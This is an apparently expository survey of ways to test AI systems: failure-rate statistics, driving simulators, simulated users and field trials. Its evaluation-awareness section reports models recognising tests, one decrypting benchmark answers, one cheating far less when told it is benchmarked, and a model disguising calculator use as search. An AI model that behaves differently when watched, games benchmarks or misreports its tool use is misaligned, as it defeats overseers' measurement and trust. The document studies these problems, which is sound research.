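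A stress test that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If testers draw n cases at random from real use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 conversations the limit is 0.3%, which allows up to 300 bad conversations in every 100,000. This formula doesn't apply to cases that testers chose themselves, because the result then depends on how hard the cases were and how widely the testers searched. Ten specialists attacking a chatbot for a month are more likely to find a weakness than one person trying for an afternoon.

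How often a system fails in ordinary use matters less when someone is trying to make it fail. Patients might send a strange message once in a million conversations, but an attacker who learns that it causes a failure can send it every time. A security team therefore wants to know the worst case, while a hospital estimating how many patients will get bad advice needs an average over the messages patients actually send.

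### Evaluation awareness

A stress test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that it could distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it expects its actions to have no real consequences. It might also use this awareness to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and decrypted the answers.

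The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read the model's written reasoning. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which the measured rate of awareness rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a set of stress tests that try to provoke extreme acts such as blackmail. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in similar real situations.

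A model's written reasoning gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, but according to a passage from Anthropic that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use anyway.

Researchers can instead ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues put this question to 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. They preferred this measure to a simple percentage because a question that mentions evaluation may lead a model to rate every transcript as more test-like.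 The AUROC stays the same if all the ratings rise equally.

The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company scored highest. But every model tended to rate transcripts from Claude models as more like real use, so the choice of transcripts can change the ranking. The wording of the questions also affected the scores, and using a fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The real conversations came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's actual traffic. A model that can identify a test when asked may also not notice one unprompted, or may not change its behavior if it does.

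Anthropic examines models' internal activity to try to measure whether they act on their awareness of being evaluated. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that signs of this awareness inside the model were linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell whether the model would behave worse outside the audit.

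Researchers can answer that question more directly by telling a model that it is in a test and seeing what changes. In November 2026, peralice gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs when the prompt didn't mention a test, and in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

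This quick experiment used only one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. In June, Anthropic had reported that evaluation awareness had only modest effects on the behaviour of another model, Claude Sonnet 5. If the Fable 5.2 result holds more widely, obvious tests will underestimate how often the model cheats. Even the 34% could be too low, since the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line.

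### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can make tests more representative and harder for models to recognise as tests by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut the conversations off after randomly chosen user messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real replies to see how accurately the tests had predicted its misbehaviour.

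The rebuilt conversations were hard to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of rebuilt ones as evaluations. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

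Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Forecasts based on the rebuilt conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of these cases. Forecasts based on the challenging prompts did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that prompts chosen for difficulty can be a poor guide to rates in use, even when they come from real users.

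Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its forecasts were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed the most, they were closer for eight, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change the most.

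The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. The method was better at detecting the behaviour than at forecasting its rate. The researchers applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, and found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release.

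OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. OpenAI therefore uses the method alongside red teaming.

Outside researchers also rarely have access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the public data were still informative.

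A hospital could use the same approach when its supplier updates the chatbot's model, if patients have agreed to the reuse of their messages. Before the first launch, the hospital would have no conversations to replay. The method tests only one new reply at a time, so it does not show what a patient would write back or whether the rest of the conversation would lead to the right care.

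## Simulated environments

In a simulator, a system acts, its artificial surroundings change in response, and the system acts again. This goes further than replaying old conversations, which tests only one reply at a time. Developers of self-driving cars and robots rely on simulators most, largely because the failures they worry about are too rare and too dangerous to wait for in real use.

### How far a car would have to drive

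Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers must drive enough miles without a fatal crash that a car with rate p would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/p, or about 3/p, which is the same rule as the 3/n limit for randomly drawn conversations.

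Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety*. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If one death occurred along the way, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but a change to its software can require new evidence, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. Less serious harms are easier to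 study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car does better. Large driverless fleets can drive that far after release, but developers need evidence before then.

### What is real and what is modelled

Myllyaho and colleagues describe fully virtual simulations, in which only the software is real. The simulator generates what the sensors would have detected, the software chooses an action, and a mathematical model of the vehicle calculates where the vehicle goes next. Testers can run thousands of dangerous situations this way without hurting anyone, but an error in any of the models can change the result.

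In one hardware-in-the-loop simulation, a group tested software that estimates the depth of microscopic robots. They photographed 3D-printed stand-ins for the robots through the system's own microscope, so the optics were real and only the robots were artificial. Testers can also introduce faults into the real parts and look for problems that appear only when hardware and software interact.

In a system-in-the-loop simulation, another group projected avatars of real road users into a shared virtual scene, where they could meet a real self-driving car at close range without danger. Car engineers often call this kind of test "vehicle-in-the-loop". They use the abbreviation SiL for "software-in-the-loop" rather than "system-in-the-loop", and software-in-the-loop tests are usually fully virtual.

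Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured how much these choices matter in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small car around an indoor track with two obstacles, then repeated the test in three kinds of simulation. One driving system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table gives the results for the harder of two obstacle layouts.

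| Set-up | Car's motion | Sensor input | Failures, camera system | Failures, depth-sensor system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual | Simulated | Simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Real track | Real | Real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 |

For the camera system, the fully virtual simulation produced failures that do not happen in reality. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones probably looked too different. In a second room with an unfamiliar background, the same system failed all three real runs but completed all three simulated ones. The simulator was too harsh in one room and too lenient in the other, so adding or subtracting a constant could not have corrected its results.

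For the depth-sensor system, the simulation created false confidence because it showed no failures, while the real car failed four times. With so few runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time even if both set-ups were equally hard. But a follow-up test supports a real difference, because the real car completed all eight runs when the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The earlier failures came from perception errors, which the idealised simulated sensor did not reproduce. Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests in every comparison, but these comparisons covered only a small car in two rooms.

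### Replayed traffic

Simulated situations can come from recordings of real traffic. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, replays its past driving with new software, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). This can reveal situations that the previous version handled correctly but the new one does not.

Waymo has also used recordings to work out what would have happened if a human safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that engineers start the software from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and calculate where the car would have gone. They check whether this path overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap does not prove there would have been a crash, because the other driver might have braked, so in some cases the engineers have to model the other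 road users too.

*AETHER* (2026), which presents a testbed for driving software, compares four driving systems in the same scenes with replayed traffic and with traffic that could react. Across 656 pairs of runs, reactive traffic reduced collisions that were not the tested car's fault by 0.28 per run. Of the 200 such collisions with other vehicles under replay, 98% were rear-end collisions. The tested car had braked hard shortly beforehand in only 6% of them, so the usual cause was probably a replayed car that kept to its recorded path when the tested car ahead was driving more slowly than the original had. Collisions that were the tested car's fault showed no clear change. Counting every collision under replay would make all four systems look much more dangerous than they were.

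### Reconstructed crashes

Ordinary recordings contain few crashes, so researchers also reconstruct real ones in simulation and replace one of the people involved with an automated driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this for Waymo in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They took the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017 and excluded those in conditions where Waymo's cars did not operate. According to Claims Journal (2021), this left 72 crashes, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

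The researchers first put Waymo's software in place of the driver who had started the crash. 9to5Google reports that it avoided a crash in all 52 of these simulations. They then put it in place of the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 82% of the crashes. The only crashes that it neither avoided nor made less severe were ones in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

The 82% is more informative than the 52 successes. If a crash happened because someone ran a red light, replacing that person with software that stops at red lights removes the cause, whereas the 82% comes from cases where the danger remained after the substitution. Both results concern situations in which human drivers had already failed, so the study could not find crashes that only an automated driver would cause, such as those that might follow a sudden stop for a harmless plastic bag. Waymo was also testing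 its own product, so the study was not independent.

Reconstruction leaves out some crashes as well. *TRACE* (2026) describes software that turns written crash reports into simulations. Of 100 reports, 35 dropped out while the software was rebuilding the road layout, and another 13 produced simulations without a collision. The remaining 52 covered only five of the eight collision types in the official classification, and 23 were head-on. If crashes on complicated roads are harder to rebuild, a car's score on the reconstructed crashes may be too high.

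The other driver's behaviour also affects the result. In the crash-based simulations of *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a fixed path, so it cannot try to avoid the car under test. Software that invents new crashes can also make the other driver behave unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) found that drivers in real crashes brake increasingly hard as the collision approaches, whereas the vehicles in two earlier crash generators mostly kept accelerating. A car that cannot avoid a vehicle that keeps accelerating might still cope with an ordinary driver who makes a mistake and then brakes.

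### Oversampling dangerous cases

Testers can also search for crashes by varying the speeds, positions and timing of other road users. They find some crashes that no driver could have prevented. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models for the search, counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment shortly beforehand, the car had at least five metres of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop (about 19 metres at 54 kilometres per hour, by its formula). Between 40% and 84% of the collisions were avoidable, depending on the driving system and set-up. The number of crashes found is therefore a poor measure of how well a car drives.

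Nor does a search give a crash rate, because dangerous situations are much more common in the simulator than on the road. Testers can correct for this if they know how much more common. Let p(x) be the share of real trips in which situation x occurs, and q(x) its share of the simulated runs. The estimated failure rate is then

rate = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where N is the number of runs, xᵢ is the situation in run i, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if that run ended in a failure and 0 if it did not. A situation that is 500 times as common in the simulator as on the road gets a weight of 1/500. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

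Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one of every 1,000 trips. Testers simulate 1,000 trips and include the child in 500 of them. The car hits the child in 50 of those trips and has no collisions in the 500 trips without the child. The raw collision rate is 5%. Each collision with the child has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the corrected rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000 trips. If the testers had sampled trips at their natural frequency, they would have needed about 500,000 simulated trips to see 50 collisions.

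The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the weights. If the child appears in one of every 200 trips, the true rate is five times as high. Developers often have to estimate such frequencies from limited data, and no weighting can account for a situation they never simulated.

Oversampling one danger also leaves fewer runs for everything else. In the example, each ordinary trip has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single collision among those 500 trips would have raised the estimate from one to about 21 in 10,000. The testers have measured the danger from the child fairly precisely, but they need many more ordinary trips to put a useful limit on the overall rate.

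### Predictions tested on a track

Even correctly weighted results describe only what happens in the simulator. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) examined whether simulated results hold in reality by running simulated tests on a real track in California. A full-size car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, hesitating partway. The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of the track and simulated 1,294 versions of this encounter, varying when the dummy set off, how far it walked before hesitating, and how long it hesitated. In about 2% of the simulated runs, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the dummy, which the researchers classed as unsafe.

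The researchers then chose seven versions and ran each several times on the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, and five of their eight track runs (62.5%) were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other five versions were safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs (93.3%) were safe. The exception was a near miss: the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation.

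The simulation was useful for choosing tests. Setting up the track took eight people half a day, and 25 runs took another half day, so the team could not have tried 1,294 versions there. But the 62.5% accuracy estimate is very rough. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

Some of the mismatch arose because an operator had to start the dummy by hand on the track. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues measured the dummy's actual movements in four track runs and simulated each run five more times. The simulated and real paths of the car still differed at their worst point by between 5 and 11 metres or seconds on average, on a measure that combines errors of distance and timing. The repeats differed from one another by about 1 to 4 on the same measure, although their settings were identical, so a single simulated run can be misleading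 even about the simulator's usual result.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough on its own to decide whether a car is ready.

### Validating the simulator

Validating a simulator means checking that its results match reality closely enough for the decision that depends on them. Engineers can compare simulated and real sensor data, send the same commands to a simulated and a real vehicle, or check whether simulated traffic moves like real traffic. They can also compare final results, as Fremont and colleagues did. A simulator that passes one of these checks may fail another. For example, a simulated image can look convincing to a person but still cause a neural network to miss a pedestrian.

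Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. All but 13 reported some kind of check, and 132 directly compared simulation with reality. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, vehicle dynamics, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. A study that checks only sensor data and vehicle dynamics gives little evidence about whether a car that passes in the simulator would also pass on the road.

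A simulator can also be accurate in the conditions where it was checked but inaccurate in others that seem very similar. In the small-car experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues sent identical steering commands to the real and simulated cars. The simulated car's turning radius was about 14% too small on right turns and 45% too small on left turns. They suspect that the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. A test that used only right turns would have made the simulator look much more accurate than it was.

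### Why ordinary driving is a poor check on crashes

Driving simulators are harder to validate for crashes, because ordinary driving contains so few of them. If a simulator is wrong only in the last second before a collision, engineers could compare it with thousands of miles of normal traffic and find no error. The vehicle may also behave differently in an emergency, when its tyres slide or its body leans sharply.

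*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a real car with its simulator in extreme manoeuvres. Both performed the same rotation, but the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and only about one tenth of the real peak roll (sideways tilt). An engineer who used the simulated roll to judge whether the car might tip over would have seriously underestimated the danger. The researchers found the fault only by comparing the two sets of measurements.

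Simulators that learn from recorded driving can also fail to reproduce crashes. These "world models" are neural networks that generate video of what could happen next, and their training recordings almost always end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of them, Vista and GEM, on 100 real crashes. Each model received the camera image from half a second before the collision and the path the car then took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the remaining videos, the car often left its path or slowed down, or the other vehicle vanished.

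Tests on ordinary driving would not have exposed this. On 50 clips without a crash, Vista and GEM each generated a false collision only 2% of the time, and a model that never generated collisions would have a rate of 0%.

The researchers then trained their own model on both ordinary driving and crash videos. It generated a collision for 86% of the 100 crash clips and 8% of the 50 safe clips. It may have had an advantage over the other two models because some of its training videos came from the same collection as the crash clips, although from a separate part.

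A small test with a real van suggests the difference affects driving decisions. In six trials, a dummy crossed in front of the van while a human drove. The researchers later used the models to choose between braking and driving on at selected moments. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to braking at all 30 moments and Vista at only nine. Before the crossing, the new model led to unnecessary braking at three of 30 moments, and Vista at none.

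### When people are missing from the simulation

A simulation can also fail because it leaves out the people who will use the system. The makers of the care-home robot in Myllyaho and colleagues' review first tried it on practice missions in a laboratory. To start an interaction, the robot displayed or spoke the prompt "touch me", meaning its touchscreen, but in later tests people touched it anywhere on its body. The laboratory missions had not revealed this problem, and a more accurate model of the building or the robot's motors would not have helped, because people had misunderstood the prompt. A chatbot's environment is mostly the person typing, so developers often simulate that person with a second language model.

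## Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the person who uses the system under test. Developers use them because recruiting real participants is slow and expensive, and because simulated users make it easy to repeat the same test whenever the system changes. The results are a good guide to how the deployed system will perform only if it succeeds and fails with simulated users in much the same way as it does with real people.

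### How a simulated conversation works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind for customer service. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. The simulated customer receives instructions, hidden from the agent, that specify an identity, a goal and sometimes a mood.

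In one task, the language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. Davis is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

The simulated customer starts the conversation. At each step, the agent either replies or calls a tool, for instance to look up the order. The customer sees the replies but not the tool calls. The conversation ends when the customer sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions.

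A program then compares the final database with the one correct outcome. In this case, the agent passes only if it recorded the return of the water bottle, changed nothing else, and included the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. Nobody has to judge the conversation, because the researchers rewrote each instruction until they were confident that it allowed only one outcome. In 2024 a shop task cost about 61 cents to run, including 23 cents for the simulated customer.

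The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so repeating a task also measures the agent's consistency. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance of succeeding in all k attempts is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate for two in a row is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task eight times in a row was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2%, so the agent must have handled some tasks reliably and usually failed others.

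The final check can miss bad behaviour, such as an agent returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm. Some tasks are also faulty, as Kirgis and colleagues found in the airline set. According to *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, even the revised benchmark contains some unsolvable tasks. Two studies from 2026 examined the more basic question of whether the simulated customers behave like real ones.

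### A comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks and collected three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the clearest differences.

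| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Agent's success rate | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

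The simulators tended to give more information early on than people did. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode when asked for details, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the user in the same task, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. An agent that receives all the details at once has less need to ask good questions.

Simulated users also pushed back less than people did. When an agent brought up a reservation for a different trip, one person replied "Wrong reservation" and later repeated it. In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking. Zhou and colleagues measured frustration and accusations by searching whole conversations for certain words, so their figures do not measure how people respond to a particular mistake.

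The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. The success rate with people has a margin of error of about four points, so the largest gap, 14 points, is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers discarded conversations in which participants played their roles poorly. This may have removed some of the confusion that a real shop deals with.

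Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they calculated 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the simulator's value and H is the human value. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index also includes agreement on success rates and on ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models did not reliably score higher, with Claude Opus 4 at 59.2 and GPT-4o mini at 72.1.

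A simulator can behave unlike people and still produce similar success rates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, the agent's success rates differed from its success rates with human customers by an average of 8.1 percentage points across five levels of difficulty. This was no more than the difference between groups of human participants, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall index was only 60.3.

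The researchers also found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent more favourably than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures. The check may still have been right in many of these cases, since a customer may be satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong item.

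### Differences between simulators and between groups of people

The choice of simulator can change the result considerably. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a nine-point difference in the agents' scores may therefore come entirely from the simulators.

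The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which they defined by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. The agent's average success rate was 50% in those runs and 45.2% with American participants.

These similar averages hide larger differences in opposite directions. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it never solved with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it solved 60% of the time in simulation. Seshadri and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between the success rates with people and with the simulator at each difficulty level, then averaged these differences, weighting each level by its share of the human conversations. For Americans, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

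Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks may have been easier than they looked, and new simulated runs might also have produced some successes on them. The sorting is less likely to explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs.

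| Participants aged 18–34 | Average gap from simulation (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The simulator matched speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Indians least well. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 39.4% of AAVE speakers, compared with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 33.4% against 52.1%, although only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. The study cannot separate dialect from race, because all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

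The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the human ones. They attributed 40.0% of the simulated failures to the user alone, compared with 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might fix the agent's tool calls and overlook misunderstandings with customers. Simulated patients also failed to predict participants' difficulties in the medical chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues.

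### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

The simplest fix is to change the simulator's instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results when they gave the simulator a name and city. Its average gap from Indian participants shrank by 7.9 points, but its gap from Kenyans grew by 8.6.

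Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 ChatGPT conversations. Given the conversation so far and a summary of the user's goal, the model learned to predict the user's next message or the end of the conversation. An AI-text detector rated its messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for those of GPT-4o playing a user.

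GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant in 65 mathematics and programming tasks when UserLM-8b played the user, and 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower score as more realistic, but they did not test the same tasks with people, and a confusing simulator would also lower the score. In the 31-simulator study, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Three other models trained to imitate people also failed to close the gap.

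In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tried to guide existing models with real conversations. Their method, CUE, converts a conversation into numbers that represent the user's behaviour and style, then turns those numbers into written instructions for the simulator. They tested it against 483 human conversations from the τ-bench study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how far each simulator's success rate was from that figure, in percentage points. PPol and RealUserSim are two other ways of giving a simulator a persona.

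| Model playing the customer | No persona | PPol | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 32 | 12 |

CUE clearly improved on the plain simulator with only one of the three models. Behaving more like a person did not always mean lower error. With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol was the most natural by both of the study's measures, but its error was more than twice the plain simulator's.

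Developers can also correct simulated results with a small human sample. Suppose the hospital tests its chatbot with 2,000 simulated patients, and 78% choose the right care. It then asks people to act out 100 of the same cases. In those 100 cases, 77 simulated patients and 64 people choose correctly, so the hospital subtracts 13 points from its original result and estimates that 65% of people would choose the right care.

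This correction may give a less precise estimate than the human results alone. If the simulated patient succeeds where the person fails in 25 of the 100 cases, and the person succeeds where the simulated patient fails in 12, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 100 human results alone would give 64%, with a margin of about nine points. The simple correction helps only if the simulator and people mostly succeed on the same cases. In Kantharuban and Mueller's test, the best simulator scored 0.62 on a measure of such agreement, where guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect match gives 1.

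Methods for checking simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built ten faults into simulators, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults, and the index from the 31-simulator study detected none. The team's own new set detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults. The new set's measures of group behaviour could not reliably detect the approval of broken work when it occurred in half of the simulated conversations.

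### What simulators can still be used for

Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators useful for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. But they argue that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator, and that claims about real users need separate evidence from people. They recommend comparing many agents in simulation first, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers should report whether the agents rank the same with people as in simulation.

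That last check matters because a simulator may not help all agents equally. A simulator that volunteers every detail helps agents that ask poor questions more than agents that ask good ones. Neither of the τ-bench studies tested whether people would rank agents in the same order, because each used only one agent with human participants.

Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that replacing people with simulated personas is equivalent to testing on a different population, provided that the method under test receives only an overall score and that this score depends only on what the method submits. But the best method for users in New York may not be the best for users in Jakarta, so this equivalence does not guarantee that simulated and real users would prefer the same system.

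Like a benchmark, a fixed simulator can show that an update has made a system worse, even if the scores before and after the update don't match the system's success rate with real people.

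## Field trials

A field trial tests the whole system with people, in its real setting or a mock one. It can directly measure whether people do better with the system than without it, while tests with simulated users give only indirect evidence. Researchers can make the comparison fair by randomly assigning who gets the system.

### Design choices

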